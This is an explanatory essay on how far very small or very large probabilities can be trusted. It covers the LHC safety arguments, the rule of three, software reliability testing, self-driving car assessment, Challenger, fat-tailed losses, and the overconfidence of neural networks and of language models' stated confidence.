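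Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, also changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work. Physicists kept the conclusion that the LHC was safe each time the argument changed. They may have had other support for it, or they may have settled on it in advance.

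Ord and colleagues did not try to estimate the LHC's risk. They asked instead how small it would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The paper calls it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, and concludes that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

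The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 and completed three runs before CERN switched it off for an upgrade in June 2026. Its record does not settle the dispute, because survival was certain if the risk was zero and had a probability of 0.999999 if the risk was one in a million, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies, since a disaster would have left nobody to record it.

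### A different correction for each case

The formula of Ord and colleagues is equivalent to mixing. In r = (1 − λ)p + λq, the original confidence p is P(X | A), the weight λ is the chance of a flaw, and the fallback q is the probability of X if there is a flaw. Mixing keeps every result between λq and 1 − λ(1 − q). Doubt about a model therefore justifies limits on confidence, but the limits depend on λ and q, which vary by case. The table uses the catastrophe example and two of Alexander's examples, assuming a 1% chance of a flaw in Alexander's.

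| Case | In-model probability | Chance of a flaw (λ) | Fallback (q) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Incumbent wins election | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| One ticket wins a billion-player lottery | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Limiting every system to probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 fits none of these cases. The reported probability would be a thousand times too high for the catastrophe and a million times too high for the lottery win, but the election forecaster would still have only a fifth of the doubt they should have.

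Choosing λ once and leaving it fixed can also go wrong, because evidence about the world is often evidence about the instrument. Suppose the tank's camera has a 1% chance of a dirty lens that always returns "open". A working camera returns "open" for 80% of open valves and 5% of the others, as before, and the prior probability of an open valve is 0.2. Mixing with λ = 0.01 and q = 0.2 gives 0.992 after ten "open" readings. Bayes' rule, with the dirty lens included as a hypothesis, gives a much lower answer:

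- The valve is open and the lens is clean: 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0213
- The valve is open and the lens is dirty: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002
- The valve is not open and the lens is dirty: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
- The valve is not open and the lens is clean: less than one in a trillion

The probability of an open valve is (0.0213 + 0.002) / 0.0313, or about 0.74, down from 0.93 after two readings. The later readings lower it because a working camera misses one open valve in five, so ten identical results in a row are suspicious. The probability of a dirty lens has risen from 1% to 32%. A designer who knows how an instrument can fail should put that failure into the model, and keep mixing for the failures nobody has thought of.

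### Small probabilities that are sound

Some very small probabilities are correct. Ord and colleagues, crediting Yudkowsky, concede that nobody could run a lottery without probabilities below one in a million. Alexander explains why doubt about the model doesn't change the lottery odds. If a billion people each hold a ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but without further information they are no more likely to have rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance in a rigged draw is still one in a billion. The expert's estimate of one in a billion for a catastrophe is different because it depends on an argument, and without the argument the probability would be higher.

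Mark Xu raises another challenge in his short essay *Strong Evidence is Common*, which warns against retreating to moderate probabilities. When he tells a stranger his name, the stranger would probably accept odds of 20:1 that his driving licence shows the name "Mark Xu". The prior odds of that name are at best about one to a million, so a few spoken words have a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Looking up a capital city on Wikipedia gives evidence of similar strength.

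Xu's example is a good argument against a floor on internal probabilities, because a floor added out of caution can make a system overconfident once the evidence arrives. If a program can't assign a probability below 0.001, it starts with odds of 1:999 that the stranger is called Mark Xu. The same likelihood ratio then raises the odds to about 20,000:1, which is a thousand times too high.

The example does not justify confidence very close to 1, because odds of 20:1 are a probability of only about 0.95. In a reply to Xu, Marcello Herreshoff supposes that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Inspecting a licence then cannot raise confidence in the name above 99.9%. Everyday evidence often makes an improbable claim probable, but much less often makes a probable claim nearly certain, because the remaining doubt is then about the evidence itself.

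Further arguments can reduce that doubt if they fail independently. Two such arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw will both be flawed one time in a million. The 2008 analysis of the LHC by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano has this structure, which Ord and colleagues praise. Black holes from the collider should decay. If they do not, they should keep their electric charge, and a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they are stable and neutral, they either grow too slowly to matter or would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

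But it is easy to overestimate how independent the two arguments are. If one flaw in ten comes from something they share, such as a theory of gravity or a wish to see the machine run, both fail at least one time in 10,000. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division. Outside work helps more. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) studied a proposed successor to the LHC, included natural ways for black holes to form that earlier analyses had not considered, and ruled out stable charged black holes.

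Some critics feared that the reasoning of Ord and colleagues would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. This is a sensible way to decide whether to drop the pencil, but it does not make the probability of disaster zero.

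Johnson reports that CERN's chief science officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero in public, not "very small". Engelen compared it to the chance that a pen will fall through a table by quantum tunnelling, which is not exactly zero although nobody has ever seen it happen. Johnson calls such comparisons a straw man, because the critics had a specific mechanism in mind. Engelen had some reason to worry that people would hear "very small" as "possible", but a report of exactly zero conceals the chance that the safety argument is wrong. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano gave in a talk has the same problem. It was the probability that a particular star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible, and the chance of an error somewhere in the astrophysics is far larger.

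Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take an expert's one in a billion at face value. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the expert's figure. This calculation answers general doubt about their method, but it assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the expert's argument is flawed, and that is the least well-supported number in the example.

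Designers of automated systems can estimate these terms better than the physicists could. The physicists had a single safety report on a collider, but a classifier issues millions of reports, and its designer can count how many of those made with confidence above 0.999 prove false. A forensic laboratory that reports one-in-a-billion DNA matches can also test how often it mixes up samples. But checking a few thousand cases and finding no errors cannot establish that the error rate is one in a million.

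## What a finite record can say about rare events

Suppose a designer tests a classifier on 1,000 cases and it gets every one right. The observed error rate is zero, but a classifier that errs on average once in 2,000 cases would get all 1,000 right about 61% of the time. A clean record makes high error rates implausible but does not show that the true rate is zero. The lowest error rate it can support depends mainly on how many cases it covers.

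### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an error on each case, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, the designer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.003. If the true error rate were above 0.3%, more than 95% of tests of that size would have found at least one error. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, a claim of one error in a million needs about three million cases without an error.

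In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a slightly different question, which was how probable an error is on the next case. After s errors in n cases, his rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean cases, that is 1/1,002, or about 0.001, a third of the 0.003 figure. The two results are compatible. Laplace assumed that every error rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. On that assumption, the expected error rate after 1,000 clean cases is 1/1,002, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.003.

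Laplace's rule never gives 0, and its estimate falls as an error-free record grows, so it acts like a floor that evidence can lower. But its starting assumption implies a 50% chance of failure on the first trial, which is strange for most machines. The assumption hardly matters when a record contains plenty of errors, but when it contains none, switching to the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, roughly halves the estimate.

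### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aviation requires far lower failure rates than any classifier's test set could support. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for critical equipment on airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Under the rule of three, supporting a rate that low would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of running a single copy.

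Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

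A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of another billion. Laplace's assumption gives nearly the same result. After 1,000 clean cases, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is 1,001/2,001.

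One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes more testing and reduces the failure probability less.

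Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people find the same problems hard. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. No feasible test can establish independence at the level required, either. Butler and Finelli consider versions that fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence could calculate a risk more than 300 times too low.

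A record of the developers' past successes has the same limits. If a company's method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, Laplace's rule still gives a one in twelve chance that the eleventh will be unreliable.

All these calculations depend on the number of independent trials, and hours matter only because a flight controller runs its trials in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that takes one input a day, and can process each test input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Image classifiers are closer to this case, since a laboratory can run millions of pictures through one in a short time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers make very long simulated tests possible, but someone must still establish that the test equipment works and that the answers used for marking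 are right.

### What recent work on self-driving cars adds

Tests are seldom the only evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

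Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure, from the car's design and its simple backup systems, that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the other 10% on a rate just above the human one. Moving from odds of 9:1 to the required 19:1 takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, which the assessor gets from 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1:9 and needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles.

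The prior belief also sets a limit. Because the assessor has said nothing about rates lower than the hundredfold goal, no amount of mileage will support a claim that the rate is below that goal.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the rule-of-three calculation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the calculation holds only if no crash was fatal and the car and its surroundings stayed the same throughout. Waymo's software and territory have changed.

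An old record can lose much of its value as evidence after such a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. If the car already has a record of 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 0.844 to 0.899, and more winter driving after that adds very little.

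A long clean record can even weaken the case that a system is safe. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, allow for some doubt that successive trials are independent. As clean trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence in safety rises at first and later falls towards zero. It falls because an unsafe system can also produce a very long clean run if easy conditions persist, and that explanation becomes more likely relative to the others as the run grows.

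Their paper also contains a practical example of Lindley's warning about zeros. A safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never raise a false alarm. The worst-case prior then assigns probability 0 to a false alarm from a good monitor, so a single false alarm reduces confidence in the monitor to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. If the assessor can justify giving each kind of failure a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover, though it may take trillions of clean trials. This is a good argument for a floor inside the calculation, but one a trillion times lower than 0.001.

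### Twenty-four clean launches

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls two estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure that came out of the inquiry. NASA's managers said they were working to a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

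The flight record was too short to distinguish the engineers' figure from the managers'. A run of 24 clean launches had a probability of 79% on the engineers' figure and 99.98% on the managers', a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the record could only put an upper bound of about 12% on the risk. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken some 300,000 clean launches. The loss of *Challenger*, however, was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or one in 68.

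A floor of 0.001 would have improved the managers' number a hundredfold, and it would still have been ten times lower than the engineers'.

Neither figure was specific to that launch. The forecast was for freezing temperatures, and engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, feared the cold would make the rubber seals fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. The engineers argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them. Anyone who knew what the engineers knew had reason to put the risk that morning well above 1 in 100.

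### From a record to a cap

The rule of three does not justify forbidding a system with only n clean cases behind it to report an error probability below 3/n, because the rule bounds the average rate for a whole class of cases, and a report concerns one case. Evidence about that case can make the class average far too low an estimate, as with *Challenger*, or far too high.

Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 test pictures that the classifier labeled correctly showed fog. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.3% for all pictures together, but about 14% for foggy pictures, based on those 20 alone. A cap at 99.7% would let the classifier report much too high a confidence for the next foggy picture.

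Suppose instead that a program reads ten-digit serial numbers from photographs and has also made no errors in 1,000 tests. The highest error rate that this record reasonably permits is 0.3%. The program reads a number from a new photograph and finds it in the manufacturer's register, which holds 10,000 numbers scattered at random among the ten billion possible ones. A misread number would appear in the register about one time in a million. Even at the 0.3% error rate, the match therefore lowers the odds of an error from about 1:332 to three in a billion. This estimate doesn't require a billion test photographs because it combines a modest record with strong evidence about this photograph.

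The figure holds only if the assumption about the register is right. If the manufacturer issues numbers consecutively, a mistake in the last digit will usually produce another valid number, so finding a number in the register is weak evidence that it is correct. This is again doubt about the model, and it may well be larger than three in a billion. But it depends on how the manufacturer issues numbers, which the designer can find out, and not on the 3/n from the test.

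So a record justifies a limit for a system that has no other evidence, and the limit should depend on the size of the record. A floor of 0.001 suits a system with about 3,000 clean cases, but it is too low for one with 30 and needlessly high for one with three million. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had proposed no fixed limit for software, and that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". They were replying to readers of their 1993 paper, who often credited them with a limit on what anyone can claim, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

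### Fat tails

The classifier's errors all counted the same, but market losses, floods and epidemics vary in size. A record of such events can also mislead because the worst one in it may be much smaller than the worst that can happen.

How small depends on the shape of the distribution. Values farther from the average become improbable very quickly under a normal distribution, the bell curve, but slowly under a fat-tailed one. The table compares the two, measuring distance in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The fat-tailed example is a Student t distribution with tail exponent 2, which the former trader Nassim Taleb uses in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). This distribution has no finite standard deviation, so its column uses the matching unit of scale.

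| Distance above the average | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 53 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 203 |
| 25 | 1 in 3.3 × 10¹³⁷ | 1 in 1,253 |

Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that nothing in past experience pointed to, that has enormous consequences, and that people explain afterwards as though it had been predictable. His best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. After 1,000 days, Laplace's rule would put the turkey's chance of going unfed the next day at about one in a thousand, and its confidence would be highest just before it is killed for Thanksgiving. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that the days are independent draws from a fixed process, which they were not.

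In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's funds by saying that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean something that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out what it would mean if losses followed a normal distribution. For large k, the probability of a loss at least k standard deviations beyond the average is close to

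e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π))

With k = 25, the numerator is e^(−312.5), or about 1.92 × 10⁻¹³⁶, and the denominator is about 62.7. The result is 3.06 × 10⁻¹³⁸ per day. At 250 trading days a year, such a day should come once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. A move expected once in 100,000 years would be between five and six standard deviations.

The MATLAB function first used for the calculation returned exactly zero for anything beyond eight standard deviations, so the calculation needed a custom function. A ban on 0 and 1 would have rejected that zero but accepted 3.06 × 10⁻¹³⁸, which is no better as a guide to the next trading day.

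Dowd and colleagues conclude that the banks were either unbelievably unlucky or incompetent. They dismiss the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that it makes no practical difference whether a probability is 10⁻¹³⁶ or 10⁻³⁶. That is true of those two numbers, but fat tails can raise the probability much further. Under the distribution in the table, a 25-unit day comes about once in five years of trading. Share prices may not have tails quite that fat, but the banks' mistake was to use a model in which such days were almost impossible.

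An extreme event is strong evidence against the normal model. Taleb heard partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, excuse their losses as a ten-standard-deviation event. Suppose someone had given the fat-tailed distribution in the table a prior probability of one in ten billion, and the normal distribution the rest. Such an event is about 6.5 × 10²⁰ times more probable under the fat-tailed distribution, so observing it would move the odds to about 65 billion to one in favour of that distribution. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends rejecting the normal distribution after any event beyond four or five standard deviations.

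The same failure appears in stock market data. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index. The fitted distribution gives a probability of 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a one-day loss above 10%, although the data include a loss of 13.84%. The paper then derives a maximum probability from the record without assuming a normal distribution, and finds that a one-day loss above 20% could happen as often as once every 11.6 years.

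A crude floor would have helped here. With a minimum probability of 0.001, the normal model would have predicted a loss above 10% once in four years of trading, which is much closer to the record than once in hundreds of trillions of years. But it would have predicted a loss above 50% just as often.

### A probability leaves out the size of the loss

Taleb objects more generally to judging risk by yes/no forecasts. The probability that a loss will exceed some threshold does not measure how far the loss will exceed it, and when losses have a fat-tailed distribution, the size of the excess can matter more than the probability.

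Suppose two traders each have a 0.1% chance of losing more than £1 million in a day. The first trader's losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so losses above £1 million average about £1.09 million. The second trader's large losses follow a power law, under which the average loss beyond a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, where α is the tail exponent. With α = 1.1, the average is £11 million. A perfectly calibrated system would report 0.001 for both traders, and a cap on reported confidence would treat them identically.

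A cap on reported confidence also doesn't protect anyone from ruin. Suppose a trade earns £2,000 on 999 days in a thousand and loses £1 million on the remaining day. A system with a floor of 0.001 reports the risk correctly. The expected profit is £998 a day (0.999 × £2,000 − 0.001 × £1,000,000), so a program that maximises expected profit will accept the trade. If the trader has only £1 million, the chance of losing nearly all of it within a year of 250 trading days is 22%. A limit on the size of the bet would prevent such a loss.

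A floor can also hide the difference between a negligible risk and one that a cautious user needs to act on. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An organisation might, for example, ignore a hazard only if its expected cost is below £1,000. It can then ignore a loss of £1 million at any probability under one in a thousand, but a loss of £1 billion only under one in a million. A system with a floor of 0.001 can never report that a billion-pound hazard has passed this test. Its users must either act on every such hazard or treat 0.001 as "negligible", in which case they will also ignore hazards whose probability really is one in a thousand.

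## Why neural networks report near-certainty on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that appeared in neither a classifier's training nor its tests, such as a teapot shown to a program that sorts photographs of cats, dogs and foxes. There is no record of how the classifier performs on such inputs, yet neural networks often report high confidence on them, sometimes exactly 1. Part of the reason is the formula that turns their calculations into probabilities.

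### Logits, softmax and rounding

A neural network classifier first computes a score for each label. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

P(label k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

If a photograph gets logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, raising e to each logit gives 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The probability of a cat is the first number divided by the sum of all three, 148.4/158.5, or 0.936. Only the gaps between the logits matter, since each gap is the log odds of one label against another. Doubling all three logits doubles the gaps and raises the probability of a cat to 0.997, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.999994.

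Softmax also divides all the probability among the listed labels, which here are cat, dog and fox. The network therefore cannot report that the teapot is none of these, and its most cautious possible output is one third for each.

For a yes-or-no question, a network usually has a single logit z, which is the log odds of "yes". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability. A logit of 18 means odds of about 66 million to one, or a probability of 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds this to exactly 1, because the nearest value it can store below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. A logit of −18 doesn't have this problem, because the same format has much finer steps near 0 and stores 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ accurately. A program can preserve the small probability of "no" by keeping the logit or by calculating that probability directly.

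Ordinary training pushes logits towards extreme values. The target for each training picture is a probability of 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, which softmax could reach only if the gaps between the right label's logit and the others were infinite. Even after a network labels a picture correctly, training can always reduce the penalty a little further by widening these gaps.

### What happens far from the training data

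In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a common type of network reports near-certainty on infinitely many meaningless inputs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

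The proof multiplies an input by a growing factor, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves it can't return. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence in its label approaches 1. The proof fails only if two labels tie for the highest rate, which almost never happens in a normally trained network.

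For example, suppose a network with two labels has logits in that last region of 0.5α for cat and 0.3α + 1 for dog. The cat logit then exceeds the dog logit by 0.2α − 1. At α = 10 the difference is 1, and the probability of a cat is 0.73. At α = 100 the difference is 19, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to 1, although the evidence for a cat is no better.

Hein and colleagues tried this with images of random noise, multiplying each image's pixel values until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But when the researchers forced the multiplied noise back into that range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence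 to at least 98.7% of the images.

Ordinary photographs of unfamiliar subjects had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.949 on its own test photographs and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten labels. Clipping the house-number probabilities at 0.99 would have lowered each by at most 0.01, so their average would still have been at least 0.79.

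Other kinds of classifier, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this fault. A radial basis function network scores each label by how close the input is to the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the K labels a probability of about 1/K.

### From temperature scaling to an extra class

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfidence. After training, the engineer divides every logit by a single number T, chosen to best calibrate the network on a separate set of familiar examples. With two labels and T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9999 has odds of 9,999:1, which become about 100:1, so the new confidence is 0.99. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and a confidence of 0.5 does not change.

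Unlike a cap, temperature scaling sets no upper limit on confidence. It cannot fix the fault that Hein and colleagues described, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after it is divided by T. The network still reaches the same confidence, but on inputs farther from the training data.

Hein and colleagues instead changed the training, teaching networks to give every label equal probability on noise images, including the worst variant a search could find near each image. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise, the lowest possible with ten labels, and from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers. Its error rate on its own test photographs hardly changed. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different labels, mean confidence stayed at 0.764. The theorem also still held, and multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 was enough to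 bring back 99.9% confidence.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) prevents this near-certainty by adding an extra label, meaning "none of these". The extra label's logit is a sum of the squared values in the network's last hidden layer, each multiplied by a positive weight. If those values grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at the same pace but the extra logit grows with α², so it eventually overtakes them. The paper proves that no ordinary label's confidence can approach 1 as an input moves outwards, whatever the type of network. For ReLU networks, the extra label almost always ends up with the highest confidence.

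The table applies temperature scaling and an extra label with a logit of 0.01α² to the two-label example.

| Factor α | Confidence in "cat" | With T = 2 | With the extra label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.721 |
| 30 | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.999999994 | 0.99993 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

At α = 30 the extra label has made almost no difference, because the guarantee applies only to inputs that are far enough away. For nearer inputs, Rashid and colleagues rely on training the extra label with 300,000 unrelated images.

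They also point out that some networks never had the fault. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard size for each input, which keeps the later logits within fixed limits. Those limits may still be wide enough to allow a confidence that rounds to 1.

### Softer labels and a worse ranking

Label smoothing counters overconfidence by changing the training targets. With ten labels and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for the right label drops from 1 to 0.91, and the target for each wrong label rises from 0 to 0.01. This is the mixing formula with λ = 0.1 and q = 0.1, applied to the targets instead of the reports. Widening the gaps between scores beyond ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, no longer lowers the training loss, because that gap matches the targets exactly.

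Label smoothing often improves accuracy, and it is so common in image classification that papers sometimes don't mention using it. In selective classification, a system accepts its most confident answers and rejects the rest, which works only if right answers tend to rank above wrong ones in confidence. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently made this ranking worse.

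The researchers trained networks that differed only in the strength of smoothing. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand labels, they measured how many of each network's answers could be accepted while keeping errors among them to 1%. For every network trained with smoothing, almost none could be. In a street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the one trained with smoothing was extremely confident and the other was much less certain.

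Smoothing would keep probabilities in the same order if the network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, but real networks fit some inputs better than others. Training adjusts each logit in proportion to the target minus the probability the network currently gives. In the ten-label example, smoothing lowers the right label's target by 0.09 and raises each wrong one by 0.01. It therefore pushes the logit of the network's preferred label down by an extra 0.09 units if that label is right and up by 0.01 if it is wrong, so confidence falls most on the answers most likely to be correct.

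After training, Xia and colleagues recovered most of the loss by dividing each input's logits by a measure of their overall size. Temperature scaling does not cause the same harm. With two labels it leaves the ranking unchanged, although with more labels it can reorder some answers.

### The confidence that language models state

The ReLU theorem does not explain overconfidence in language models. Most of them use a form of layer normalisation, and their input is text, which a user cannot multiply by 100. Their softmax also gives the probability that a particular word or word fragment comes next, not the probability that a statement is true. Users who want the latter often ask the model to state it.

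According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Their stated confidence had an AUROC close to 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means a signal is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The models' internal activity contained better information, since simple classifiers trained on it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

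In one comparison, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their own word probabilities, depending on the task. The most serious failures came when a model stated high confidence even though its accuracy was low and its word probabilities were spread over several answers, a sign that it was unsure.

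The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects how often it overstates it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to choose a number, usually 5, the top of the scale. A designer who asks for a number in order to cap it may therefore be using the least reliable of these formats.

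Language models can report confidence levels that are inconsistent with each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of four answers to a multiple-choice question. Only one answer could be correct, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the models treated the answers as their own, and from about 135% to 243% when a user supplied them. A total of 315% averages 79% per answer, so capping confidence at 99% could leave all these totals unchanged.

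*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced part of the problem to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components much improved calibration. The paper suggests that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may strengthen this tendency.

Better calibration would still leave many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Yona, Geva and Matias found that published methods usually have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

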